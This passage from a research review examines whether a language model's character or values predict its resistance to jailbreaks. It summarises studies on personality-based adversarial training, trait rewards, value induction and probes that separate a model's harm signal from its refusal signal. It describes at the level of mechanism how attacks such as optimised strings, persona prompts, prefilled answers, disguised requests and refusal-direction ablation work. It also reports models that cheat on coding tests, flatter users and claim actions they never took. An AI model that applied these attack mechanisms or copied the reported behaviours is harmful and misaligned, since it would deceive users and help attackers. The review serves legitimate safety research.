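Robustness overlaps only partly with other good behavior. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of .72 between refusing harmful tasks and resisting jailbreaks, using different tests and adjusting for knowledge, which is evidence against a complete separation. But the developers' profiles and the weak loading for answers that an attacker has begun suggest that the two are not a single trait. The overlap seems to be largest when an attacker pushes or persuades, and smallest when the attack exploits how models process text. Differences between developers may account for much of the overlap, and Petrova and Burden's figure of 60.2% is probably too high an estimate of what good behavior in general has in common.

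None of the three studies measured stated values. Contreras found a "good assistant" factor in models' self-descriptions, but nobody has shown that it matches the general alignment factor in their behavior. Even if the two were related, the resulting link between stated values and robustness would be weak. Suppose a values questionnaire correlated at .30 with the general alignment factor, a generous assumption given that Contreras found an average correlation of .09 between self-description and observed behavior. If the factor were the only link, the questionnaire would correlate at .30 × .800 = .24 with general adversarial robustness, and at .30 × .493 = .15 with resistance to answers that an attacker has begun. A study would need about 130 models to have a good chance of detecting the correlation of .24, and about 350 to detect the one of .15.

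## Does training a model's character change its robustness?

Good behavior and robustness might go together only because careful developers work on both. Researchers can rule out this explanation by making two copies of a model, training one to have a better character, and attacking both. If the trained copy is harder to break, the training is the reason.

A test of whether character affects robustness should give one copy of a model character training that leaves out harmful requests and refusals, since practice at refusing would teach resistance directly. The other copy should get the same amount of training aimed at something else, because almost any further training can change a model's robustness, as it did with Tülu 3.

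Training a harmful character into a model can make it easier to jailbreak, as Su and colleagues found with two models. This doesn't show that improving an ordinary assistant's character would make it harder to jailbreak. An assistant that already refuses nearly every harmful request made without a jailbreak may fail under attack for reasons that a better character wouldn't remove.

### Training on personality statements

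Surprising evidence comes from Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), which trains a model on just 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires, none of which mention dangerous requests or refusals. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method in May. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, revised the method in July and tested it on more models.

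The training repeats a short cycle:

1. The model reads a statement such as "I insult people" and an instruction to say whether it applies to the model personally. The right answer is "I do not agree with this statement."
2. An algorithm searches for a disturbance of the model's internal activity that makes the wrong answer as likely as possible.
3. With the disturbance in place, the algorithm adjusts the model to make the right answer more likely again.

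In symbols, the training looks for

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*, *y*) ]

*x* is a statement, *f*(*x*) is the model's internal activity as it processes *x*, and *y* is the right answer. *δ* is the disturbance, and *ε* limits its size. *L* measures how unlikely the model is to give the right answer, and *θ* is the parts of the model that training can change. The inner maximization finds the attacker's most damaging *δ*, and the outer minimization finds the *θ* that makes the resulting *L* as small as possible.

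Earlier researchers had used the same procedure, called latent adversarial training, on thousands of harmful requests paired with refusals. LPA replaces those requests with personality statements, in the hope that a model that keeps a good character under disturbance will also keep its refusals. The May version had 45 statements for the model to accept, about traits such as conscientiousness and cooperation, and 21 for it to reject, about flattery, making things up and malice. The main July version used only undesirable statements. Some of these, such as "I leave my belongings around," have little to do with harm or even with language models.

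The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the training. The Llama results come from the May study and the Mistral results from the July one.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 17% → 5% | 3% → 3% | 79% → 33% |
| Optimised strings, first method | 27% → 0% | 40% → 34% | 78% → 3% |
| Optimised strings, second method | 18% → 0% | 17% → 12% | 74% → 1% |
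| Adapted templates | 12% → 0% | 7% → 6% | 81% → 1% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 25% → 3% | 15% → 11% | 73% → 25% |
| Rewriting with a branching search | 26% → 6% | 21% → 20% | 68% → 17% |

In Merzouk and colleagues' main experiment, on Qwen3-8B, success rates fell to zero or nearly zero for plain requests and all five attacks. Llama 2 hardly improved. Le and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 2 more intensively, which cut the success rate of the first kind of optimised string from 40% to 16%, but the model's score on harmless requests dropped from .78 to .60.

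After training, plain requests to Mistral succeeded 33% of the time, but requests with an optimised string attached succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time, so an attacker would have done better without the string. The 3% therefore shows that a particular attack stopped working, but it doesn't measure how hard the model is to break. The result is also unexpected for a model that had come to care more about harm, since such a model ought to get better at refusing plain requests first. Merzouk and colleagues stopped after eight training steps on this model, compared with 30 on Qwen3, so longer training might have removed this pattern.

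The models stayed useful by most measures. Llama 3's score fell from 63.0% to 61.4% on a broad knowledge test and from 75.4% to 73.7% on school mathematics. Its conversation rating fell a little more, from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 10.

Refusals are a bigger concern, because a model that turns down anything suspicious will withstand attacks without having learned much about harm. Both studies used 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model in the May study refused 97.3% of them. In the July study, Qwen3 refused 66%, up from 53% before the training, while a copy trained on harmful requests and refusals refused 99%. More frequent refusal therefore explains part of Qwen3's gain in resistance to attacks, but probably not all of it. It could explain most of the May model's resistance, but that is hard to tell without a refusal rate from before the training.

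### The statements or the disturbances

LPA teaches a model to describe itself as decent while also training it to keep its answers steady when its internal activity is disturbed. If the self-description explains the result, that is striking evidence that character and robustness are linked, but if the disturbances explain it, training on almost any text might have worked.

Merzouk and colleagues tested this by altering the statements. One copy of Qwen3 learned the reverse of the intended answers, so it agreed that it insults people and denied that it loves to help. Another learned randomly assigned answers, and a third learned statements about unrelated traits, such as artistic interests. The success rate of plain harmful requests could fall to 5% or less for all of these copies, including the one trained to claim a nasty character.

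The altered copies' 5% success rate is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that good character produced the robustness, because the copies had also lost some of their abilities. When they reached 5%, the main version led them by at least 19% on a short knowledge test. A less capable model is also less useful to an attacker, so a low success rate means less. The comparison covered only plain requests, so it doesn't show whether the altered copies would have resisted jailbreaks.

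The May study also tested reversed answers on Llama 3, but got a different result. The reversed copy stayed useful, with a conversation rating of about 7.6, but its robustness improved little. The first kind of optimised string succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 27% on the original model. Two other attacks worked about as well as before, and the branching search succeeded more often, at 38% compared with 26%. Le and colleagues conclude that the traits themselves are responsible for LPA's success. They describe the reversed copy as worse than the original on most attacks, but apart from the branching search, this rests on differences of one or two percentage points.

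The two results are compatible if the July team trained its altered copies for longer. Training on sensible, consistent statements would then make a model robust before it starts to break down, while training on reversed statements would do so only afterwards. The content of the statements would still matter, but mainly because it determines how much the training damages the model before making it robust.

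The model may instead just learn to say no, since every correct answer in the main July version is a rejection. Versions that also included statements to agree with had similar success rates, which counts against this explanation, although they lost more of their usefulness. The team also tested removing a sentence from the training instructions that allowed the model to decline a question and supplied the wording of a refusal. The success rate on plain requests was still only 4%.

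Neither study included the most informative control, a copy trained on the same 66 statements without the disturbances. Such a copy would directly test the link between stated values and robustness by showing whether teaching a model to endorse good conduct makes it harder to jailbreak. The statements alone would probably have little effect, since models' self-descriptions track their behavior only loosely.

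The limited indirect evidence suggests that the disturbances account for the gain in robustness. In the July study, attack success fell steadily as the permitted disturbance grew, and fairly small disturbances produced most of the benefit. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related defence that imitates the internal activity of a jailbroken model. When the researchers removed the adversarial part of that training, Llama 3 8B improved slowly and levelled off at a worse result.

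Neither LPA study reports whether the trained models became more conscientious or agreeable in ordinary conversation, so the training may have changed only their answers to some questionnaire items rather than their character.

### Rewarding good behavior directly

OpenAI's experiment avoids this problem because it trained the model's conduct rather than its self-description. Jagadeesh and colleagues, who found the weak correlations between alignment tests, wrote descriptions of 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model turned these into realistic conversations in 12 fields, each with criteria for a good answer. A conversation about truthfulness might require the assistant to correct an unsupported medical claim, and one about planning for risks might involve a firmware update that could go wrong.

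The researchers then trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it gives good answers. The new conversations made up 5% of one copy's training. The baseline copy received the same amount of training, all of it standard. The first copy did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behavior, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and three tests showed a statistically significant decline.

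The gains spread well beyond the training material. Another copy, trained only on conversations about health, improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. One of these tests measures whether the model cheats on coding tasks that it can't complete honestly. The health-trained copy scored .400 for not cheating, against .136 for the baseline. We would expect this if the training had shifted a general disposition, as the persona selection model predicts.

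Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the better behavior would persist when they tried to undo it with a persona prompt at the start of each conversation. In one prompt, they told the model to be a medical adviser who gives misleading and overconfident guidance. In another, they asked for mental health responses that the model isn't supposed to give. For comparison, they used a third prompt to ask for a careful and helpful medical adviser. Scores are averages over five tests of health and mental health, and higher is better.

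| Prompt | Baseline | Trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | .395 | .455 |
| Harmful medical persona | .144 | .336 |
| Harmful mental health persona | .184 | .423 |
| Helpful medical persona | .483 | .548 |

The harmful medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 64% and the trained model's by 26%. The difference between the two drops was .132 points (95% interval .052 to .212). The helpful persona raised both scores by about .09, so training made the model less responsive to harmful instructions without making it less responsive to helpful ones. This is the strongest sign in any of these studies that changing a model's character can make it somewhat more robust.

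The team also checked whether the conversations themselves produced the effect, regardless of which behavior they rewarded. They trained another copy on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This copy did not differ significantly from the baseline on any of ten representative tests, while the copy rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. LPA lacks this kind of control. However, the researchers report this comparison only for general tests of behavior and not for the persona prompts, so it doesn't show that the reward for good traits produced the resistance.

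The trained model also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain the general improvement, because the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions both models answered. They do not report this comparison for the persona prompts.

This kind of persona prompt is a mild attack. It openly asks for bad behavior, nobody adapted it to the model, and the medical version tries to make the advice worse rather than extract something dangerous. The mental health persona is closer to a jailbreak, and the trained model resisted it even better. But the training conversations included health questions and some adversarial framing, so part of the model's resistance may have come from practice with similar prompts rather than from its character.

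Jagadeesh and colleagues also attacked the model by training it to give bad medical advice, then measured how far the damage spread. On three tests unrelated to health, the model trained on beneficial traits lost 0.26 points less on average than the comparison model. On two health tests, which the harmful training targeted directly, it lost only 0.07 points less.

The comparison in this experiment is less fair because the other model had not gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that long reinforcement learning might make any behavior harder to dislodge, whether or not the training rewards beneficial traits. They describe the result as preliminary and call for tests with stronger prompt attacks and longer harmful training.

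### Holding a character against instructions to drop it

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) asked how firmly a model holds a character it has been given. They trained three small open models to adopt 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, one devoted to human flourishing and one that secretly sabotages the user.

For each character, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions in that character, and the small model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then produced its own training material by writing reflections on its beliefs and values and holding long conversations with a copy of itself. These conversations often elaborated on the character beyond the original statements.

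In the main test, the researchers added instructions to 500 ordinary prompts telling the model to stop role-playing and answer as its real self. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the answer. Averaged over the three models, it recognised fully trained characters more accurately than those created with a standing instruction or by adjusting the model's internal activity. Characters created only with a standing instruction often reverted to the usual helpful assistant.

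In a second test, the original, untrained model gave the first answer, the user wrote "Tell me more," and the trained model continued. On a scale where 1 is perfect recognition, adding the self-written material raised the score from .79 to .95 for Llama 3.1 8B, from .66 to .86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from .84 to .95 for Gemma 3 4B. The trained models could evidently keep their new manner even when the conversation began with an answer in the old one.

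These are good results on the stability of a character, but the tests included no harmful requests designed to get past a refusal, and the classifier identified which character was speaking without checking whether the answer was safe. A sarcastic assistant that gave dangerous instructions sarcastically would have passed. In one of the team's examples, the original Llama declines to say where to buy steroids, and the trained versions also decline, each in its own style. The example shows that training changed how the model refused, but it is little evidence of how easily someone could talk the model out of refusing.

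Training a model to hold its character more firmly protects people only if the character is a good one. Suppose that the trained character is a saboteur who helps with 80% of harmful requests, and that the model might lapse into an ordinary assistant who helps with 1%. By the formula given earlier for role-play attacks, raising the chance that the model stays in character from 50% to 75% raises the chance of harmful help from 40.5% to about 60%.

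### When stronger values make a model less safe

Training a model to have a character that sounds good can still make it less robust. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on a standard set of empathetic conversations made three of four models easier to jailbreak. Training on conversations with a less agreeable persona kept the models at least as safe as before and made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B considerably harder to jailbreak.

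This is awkward for LPA, which counts agreeableness among the traits that should make a model safe. One of the statements it expects a good model to deny is "I contradict others", although refusing a request is a way of contradicting someone. The problem may be that psychologists' measures of agreeableness cover both caring about people and going along with them. A model that resists persuasion needs to care about people without going along with them too much. If LPA works despite such statements, that is another reason to suspect that their content isn't what makes it work.

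Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, strengthened 15 values, one at a time, in eight open models. They found that positive values made the models safer, but every value made them more validating and sycophantic. The safety results concern how the models handled unsafe questions, so they don't show whether the added sycophancy would help a persuasive attacker. The training examples also came from existing collections of preferred answers, some of them assembled to teach harmlessness, so a model trained on "honesty" may also have learned to refuse some requests.

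An older study, *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found more troubling effects. The researchers trained 154 copies of Llama 2 7B, each on a different profile of ten human values. Most of the profiles came from real people in a European survey. When the copies completed sentences chosen to provoke toxic text, they produced it 30.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the original model. The copies can't have learned this directly from the training texts, since only five of more than 8,000 were potentially toxic.

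The effects depended on the value and the kind of harm. Copies that put more weight on power gave more hateful and discriminatory answers but fewer harmful answers about deception or violence. More weight on hedonism went with more harmful answers in several categories. Surprisingly, more weight on universalism, which stands for tolerance and the protection of all people, also went with more harmful answers about deception and political campaigning. With ten values and 25 categories of harm, about a dozen such links would look significant by chance, so no single link deserves much confidence.

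Choi and colleagues then told the copies with strong universalism to disregard that value. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, their average score for deceptive requests fell from 3.43 to 2.69, while an instruction to be safe lowered it only to 2.91. This strengthens the evidence for a link with universalism. But the study used only plain requests, so it shows that training particular values can change default safety but doesn't directly test susceptibility to jailbreaks.

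Prompts that assign values to a model can also affect its safety for reasons unrelated to those values. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced an increase in harmful compliance to a general tendency to follow instructions, which such prompts strengthen regardless of which value they name. An experiment that instructs a model to hold certain values may therefore also make it more obedient, and the two changes can have opposite effects on its robustness.

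### How strong the attacks were

None of these studies set a skilled human attacker against a model with an improved character. LPA withstood the hardest tests, which included strings optimised by an algorithm against the trained model itself, but Merzouk and colleagues didn't design an attack aimed at its weak points. All the models had only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. LPA worked very well on two models, less well against rewritten requests on Mistral, and hardly at all on Llama 2.

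Training that rewards good conduct has been tested only against a fixed persona prompt and a round of harmful training. The persona prompt did roughly half as much damage to the trained model as to the baseline in the medical case, and about a seventh as much in the mental health case. That is a worthwhile gain against users who instruct an assistant to behave badly, but it falls far short of the robustness of one well-defended system, which withstood seven hours of expert work. Nobody has measured how much the same training would help against an attacker who argues well, lies plausibly and can start again after every refusal.

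## Does a jailbroken model still recognise the harm?

An attack success rate measures how often a model gives way, but not what goes wrong inside it. The model may recognise that a request is harmful and comply anyway, in which case endorsing harmlessness and resisting attack depend on different mechanisms. The attack may instead hide the harm, so that the model mistakes a dangerous request for an innocent one, though its values might be sound. Or the attack may change what the model judges to be wrong, which would mean that its values have shifted or that it has taken on a character with different values.

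Much of the evidence comes from linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies the numbers inside a network by fixed weights, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, then check whether the probe sorts new examples correctly.

A related method finds a direction by subtraction:

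*v* = average of *h*(*x*) over harmful requests − average of *h*(*x*) over harmless requests

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's internal activity on request *x*. Researchers can measure how far the activity on a new request lies along *v*, or shift the activity along *v* and see how the answer changes.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when researchers removed one direction from their activations, and refused harmless requests when researchers added it. Other researchers often assumed that this direction represented harmfulness, so that a model without it would not recognise a request as harmful.

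Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that this assumption was mistaken for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They measured each model's activity at the end of the user's request and again after the formatting markers that follow it, just before the answer. At the end of the request, the activity reflected whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to grant a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Just before the answer, it reflected whether the model was about to refuse, regardless of whether the request was harmful.

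They then tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Models usually refuse the requests they judge harmful, but here judging a request harmful would lead to "Certainly" and refusing would lead to "No", so the test can distinguish the two. When the request was harmless, pushing the model's activity along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

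*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar division in a multilingual model. The signal for harm appears in the middle layers and is almost unrelated to the much larger change in later layers that accompanies a refusal.

Refusal has turned out to be less simple than the 2024 result suggested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities, and reports a different direction for each. But pushing the model's activity along any of these directions had much the same effect, with more refusals of harmful requests accompanied by more refusals of harmless ones. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) searched for a single direction that would show whether a small Qwen model was about to refuse. The best one scored .73, while a probe using all of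 the model's activity scored about .85.

Harm and refusal can be separate signals in a model and still be closely connected. Kwon first concluded that refusal depends on something other than harm, but later withdrew the claim. That analysis included many harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), which models often refuse. When Kwon varied harm and alarming words separately, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8% of those that didn't, although these two sets also differed in other ways. Harm is therefore the main trigger for refusal in this model, and alarming words are a secondary one.

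### What each attack changes

Zhao and colleagues also examined harmful requests that had succeeded. The table gives the share of these requests that the model's own harmfulness signal still marked as harmful.

| What succeeded | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Templates | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasion | 42% | 65% | 75% |
| Plain requests | 94% | 59% | 55% |

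The signal doesn't simply mark everything as harmful. It correctly classified at least 78% of the harmless requests that each model had wrongly refused.

The results for optimised strings fit the security view. When a near-gibberish string is added to a dangerous request, the model still recognises the harm, but the string seems to interfere with a later step between recognition and refusal.

Persuasion gave mixed results. More than half of the persuasive prompts that worked on Llama 2 registered as harmless, so in those cases the model seems to have complied because it didn't recognise the harm. The rest, and most of those that worked on the other two models, still registered as harmful, which is what one would expect of a value that gives way under pressure.

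*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found similar differences between three other attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Giving the model a persona left the harm signal active but suppressed the refusal signal. Rewriting the request with a second model suppressed the harm signal, and the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. Disguising the request as a programming task suppressed both signals, so the request looked much like a harmless one.

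Chua and colleagues also measured the models' activity during the answer. The harm signal returned strongly under the persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly under the programming disguise. If this signal reflects recognition of the harm, deception excuses only the beginning of the answer. A chemist who realises halfway through an explanation that he is describing a poison can still stop. But they derived the signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may only detect harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since it treats the production of harmful content as a distinct process shared across types of harm.

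Chua and colleagues then trained the models to activate both signals together on harmful requests. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9% for Llama and from 63% to 13% for Qwen. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples lowered it to 16% and 26%, but it also made the models refuse 24% and 34% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the new method, they refused about 3%.

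The programming disguise remained the most successful attack, at 29% and 34%. This makes sense if the training works by connecting recognition of harm to refusal, because there is little to connect when the model doesn't recognise the harm. The training also strengthened the harm signal itself, so the connection may not be the whole explanation. Still, a developer can apparently make a model more robust by using the harm it already recognises, without teaching it a new view of what is harmful.

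Some attacks begin the model's answer for it. Kwon's harm probe had an average score of .975 on the requests that Qwen2.5 1.5B granted under this attack, .966 on those it normally refused and .055 on harmless ones. Such attacks seem to offer the clearest case of recognition without refusal. Part of the result is trivial, though, because the probe reads the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the attacker's words, so those words couldn't have changed the score.

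In a more informative experiment, Kwon used a version of the model with no safety training and weakened the influence of the attacker's opening on the words that followed. The share of answers with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when other connections were weakened by the same amount. The attack therefore relies mostly on language models' general tendency to continue a text as it began. This is good evidence for the security view of this attack and may explain why resistance to it was so weakly related to good behavior in general.

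### Why a probe reading doesn't prove knowledge

A probe may respond to the wording of a request instead of its meaning, so these results may not show that the models recognise harm, though Zhao and colleagues speak of a model's internal "belief". *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new ones. Kwon's probe gave harmful requests an average score of .97 when they were phrased like those in its training data and .49 when they weren't. It wasn't responding only to alarming words, since harmless requests that contained them averaged .21.

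A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use, so experiments that change the signal are better evidence than probes. When Kwon added the harm direction back during an attack, refusals rose to 48%, compared with 14% for a random direction of the same size. The signal can evidently influence refusal, but this result doesn't establish how much influence it has without intervention.

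Even if a jailbroken model really does recognise harm, that wouldn't show that it cares about avoiding it. A probe for harm can't distinguish a model that values avoiding harm but complies anyway from one that complies because it knows what others consider harmful but doesn't share their values.

### Whether jailbreaks share an internal component

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that many types of jailbreak change a model's activity in similar ways, which is a reason to look for a common weakness behind them. For each type of jailbreak that worked, they calculated the average change it made to the model's activity. In four models that are easy to jailbreak, the average similarity between these changes was between .49 and .66, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction.

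They then took the change that one type of jailbreak produces and subtracted it while the model answered jailbreak prompts of other types. All of these prompts had worked before, but with the change subtracted, between 0% and 14% did, depending on the model and the change. Subtracting a random change of the same size left 57% to 71% of them working. Even subtracting the change produced by optimised strings defended against jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

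Lower perceived harm is a large part of what the jailbreaks share, at least in most models. When Ball and colleagues removed the harm component from the change they subtracted, the share of successful attacks in Vicuna 13B rose from 2% to 48%. In MPT 7B it rose only from 5% to 7%, so something other than perceived harm must be involved there. The types of jailbreak that lowered perceived harm most were not the most successful.

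*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025), a study of 35 attack methods on five models, seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers trained probes to predict from a model's activity whether an attack would succeed. On attack methods included in the training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% for three of the models. On a method left out of training, they often did worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features.

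Both results can be true because Ball and colleagues measured what an attack does to a model, whereas Kirch and colleagues tried to tell successful attempts from failures. Most attacks could affect a model in much the same way even if the signs that one type will succeed don't help predict the success of another. Attack success rates show a similar pattern, in which models have a general level of susceptibility as well as weaknesses to particular attacks.

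A component shared across jailbreaks is evidence against a version of the security view that treats each jailbreak as an isolated bug, but it isn't necessarily a weakness of character. If jailbreaks are alike mainly in making requests look less harmful, the common weakness is mostly in how the model recognises harm.

### Successful attacks tend to look less harmful

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found that the strength of the harm signal in Llama 3.1 8B made a considerable difference to whether an attack worked. It would make little difference if models usually recognised the harm and complied anyway. They gave the model 100 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside jailbreak prompts, which raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 27%. They also calculated a harm score from the model's internal activity before it answered.

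The jailbreaks that worked tended to look less harmful to the model than the ones that failed. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed jailbreak, the successful one had the higher harm score only 22% of the time (95% interval 11% to 34%), compared with the 50% expected if the score were unrelated to success.

Luo and colleagues conclude from this that a filter using the score would mostly block attacks that would have failed anyway. With a false alarm rate of about 5%, it would block 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones.

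A score that is inversely related to an attack's success is still informative about what the model registers. The more harm the model registered, the less likely it was to comply. Kwon saw a weaker form of this pattern after toning down an attack so that it succeeded on only 29 of 70 requests. The requests the model still refused tended to have higher harm readings.

Milder requests may both look less harmful and be easier to get answered, but this probably doesn't explain all of the link between low harm scores and success. The link remained when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how harmful each request looked without the jailbreak and for the type of jailbreak. The same reversal did appear among the plain requests, which fits the explanation, but only five of those requests succeeded.

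The pattern was stronger in a Qwen model, though that result rests on only ten successes, and absent in a Mistral model that granted 68% of the harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The Llama result rests on 27 successes counted by one automated judge. A second judge counted only 14, but the 22% figure stayed the same.

Luo and colleagues could predict whether an attack would succeed much better by training a probe directly on whether attacks succeeded. The probe ranked a successful attack above a failed one 93% of the time, and 88% of the time for a family of jailbreak prompts it had not seen. This looks more encouraging than the results of Kirch and colleagues, probably because the prompts Luo and colleagues used were all similar templates.

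These findings are evidence against the strongest version of the view that a model doesn't fully hold values that give way under attack. If the harmfulness of a request didn't affect how the model responds, attackers would gain nothing by making the request look less harmful. The pattern fits better with Millière's account, in which harmlessness is one disposition among several and can be overridden when an attacker weakens it or strengthens a competing one. But a simple harm detector that triggers refusal above some threshold would produce the same pattern, so these findings don't show that the model cares about harm in any richer sense.

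### Asking compliant models what they think is wrong

Probes measure a model's judgments only indirectly. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj came closest to a direct test by making models compliant and then questioning them. They trained some copies of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on harmful answers, rewarded other copies for complying with harmful requests, and suppressed the refusal direction in the rest. All three interventions made the models almost fully compliant, but they did so by changing the models themselves, which a jailbreak prompt does not do. The results may therefore not carry over to ordinary jailbreaks.

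The copies rewarded for compliance still judged harmful requests much as the original models did. When asked about a request, they rated it as a clear violation of policy that a safe assistant should refuse, but they carried it out when it was given as an instruction. Training on harmful answers destroyed these judgments in both Llama and Qwen. Suppressing refusal left them almost intact in Llama and weakened them in Qwen.

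A standard test of ethical judgment gave a similar picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original | Rewarded for compliance | Refusal suppressed | Trained on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, commonsense morality | 72.3 | 72.7 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen, utilitarianism | 63.9 | 65.4 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen, virtue | 92.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 80.1 |
| Llama, commonsense morality | 70.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 | 52.2 |
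| Llama, utilitarianism | 70.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama, virtue | 87.0 | 70.2 | 87.4 | 35.2 |

The test's two other parts, on duty and justice, reveal nothing, because even the original models scored about 50% on them.

The most striking case is the rewarded copy of Qwen, which complied with almost everything, yet its ethical judgments were as good as before. Someone who saw only those judgments would have had no reason to distrust it. The rewarded copy of Llama is a less clear example because it lost 9 points on commonsense morality and 17 on virtue.

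Scores on personality questionnaires also shifted most after training on harmful answers. The rewarded copy of Qwen scored close to the original on a test of ordinary personality traits but differed more on a test of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. The rewarded copy of Llama also differed from its original on the second test. A questionnaire could therefore have detected some of the change if it covered the right traits.

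The models' descriptions of their own safety were much less useful. In the sample answers that Kabir and Tiganj print, most of the altered copies rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests, much like the models trained on insecure code that described themselves as aligned. Several altered copies of Llama described themselves as more likely than a typical assistant to comply, but so did the unaltered Llama, so that answer wasn't a sign of tampering.

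Kabir and Tiganj also told the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the rewarded Qwen's score fell from 5.0 to 1.0, while the score of the copy trained on harmful answers fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. They infer that rewarded models keep an awareness of harm that a reminder can reactivate, and that models trained on harmful answers have lost it. The Llama results don't support this contrast. The rewarded copy's score fell from 5.0 to 2.7, and the score of the copy trained on harmful answers fell slightly further, from 4.9 to 2.5.

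The rewarded models seem to have become servile rather than malicious. They claimed to have carried out actions they had no means of performing, and they made up facts about things that don't exist. The rate at which Llama went along with questions about nonexistent things rose from 16% to 97%. Further training brought that rate down to 2%, but compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%. A model can evidently relearn its limits and still comply with most harmful requests.

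The copies trained on harmful answers look more like models whose values have changed, because their judgments, personality scores and ethical answers shifted together. But they also lost abilities. The Llama copy's score on school mathematics fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, so its poor ethical answers may have come from general damage. Qwen's mathematics score fell much less, from 83.8% to 74.6%, so a change of values is more plausible for Qwen, although its ability to follow instructions fell sharply. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the training settings differed between the methods and may account for some of the damage.

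On the replacement view, a model with a new character should give different answers. The rewarded Qwen is poor evidence for this view, because its compliance changed completely while its ethical answers didn't change at all. Its judgments about policy matter less here, because a criminal character could also say which requests break the rules. The copies trained on harmful answers fit the replacement view better, as does the "evil" activity that Su and colleagues saw during successful jailbreaks.

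The persona result from Chua and colleagues is the most relevant to attacks by prompt, but it is ambiguous. One would expect an active harm signal and a suppressed refusal signal both from a villain who knows he is doing harm and from an assistant who knows better but gives in. Telling them apart would require asking an unaltered model the same ethical questions during a successful attack.
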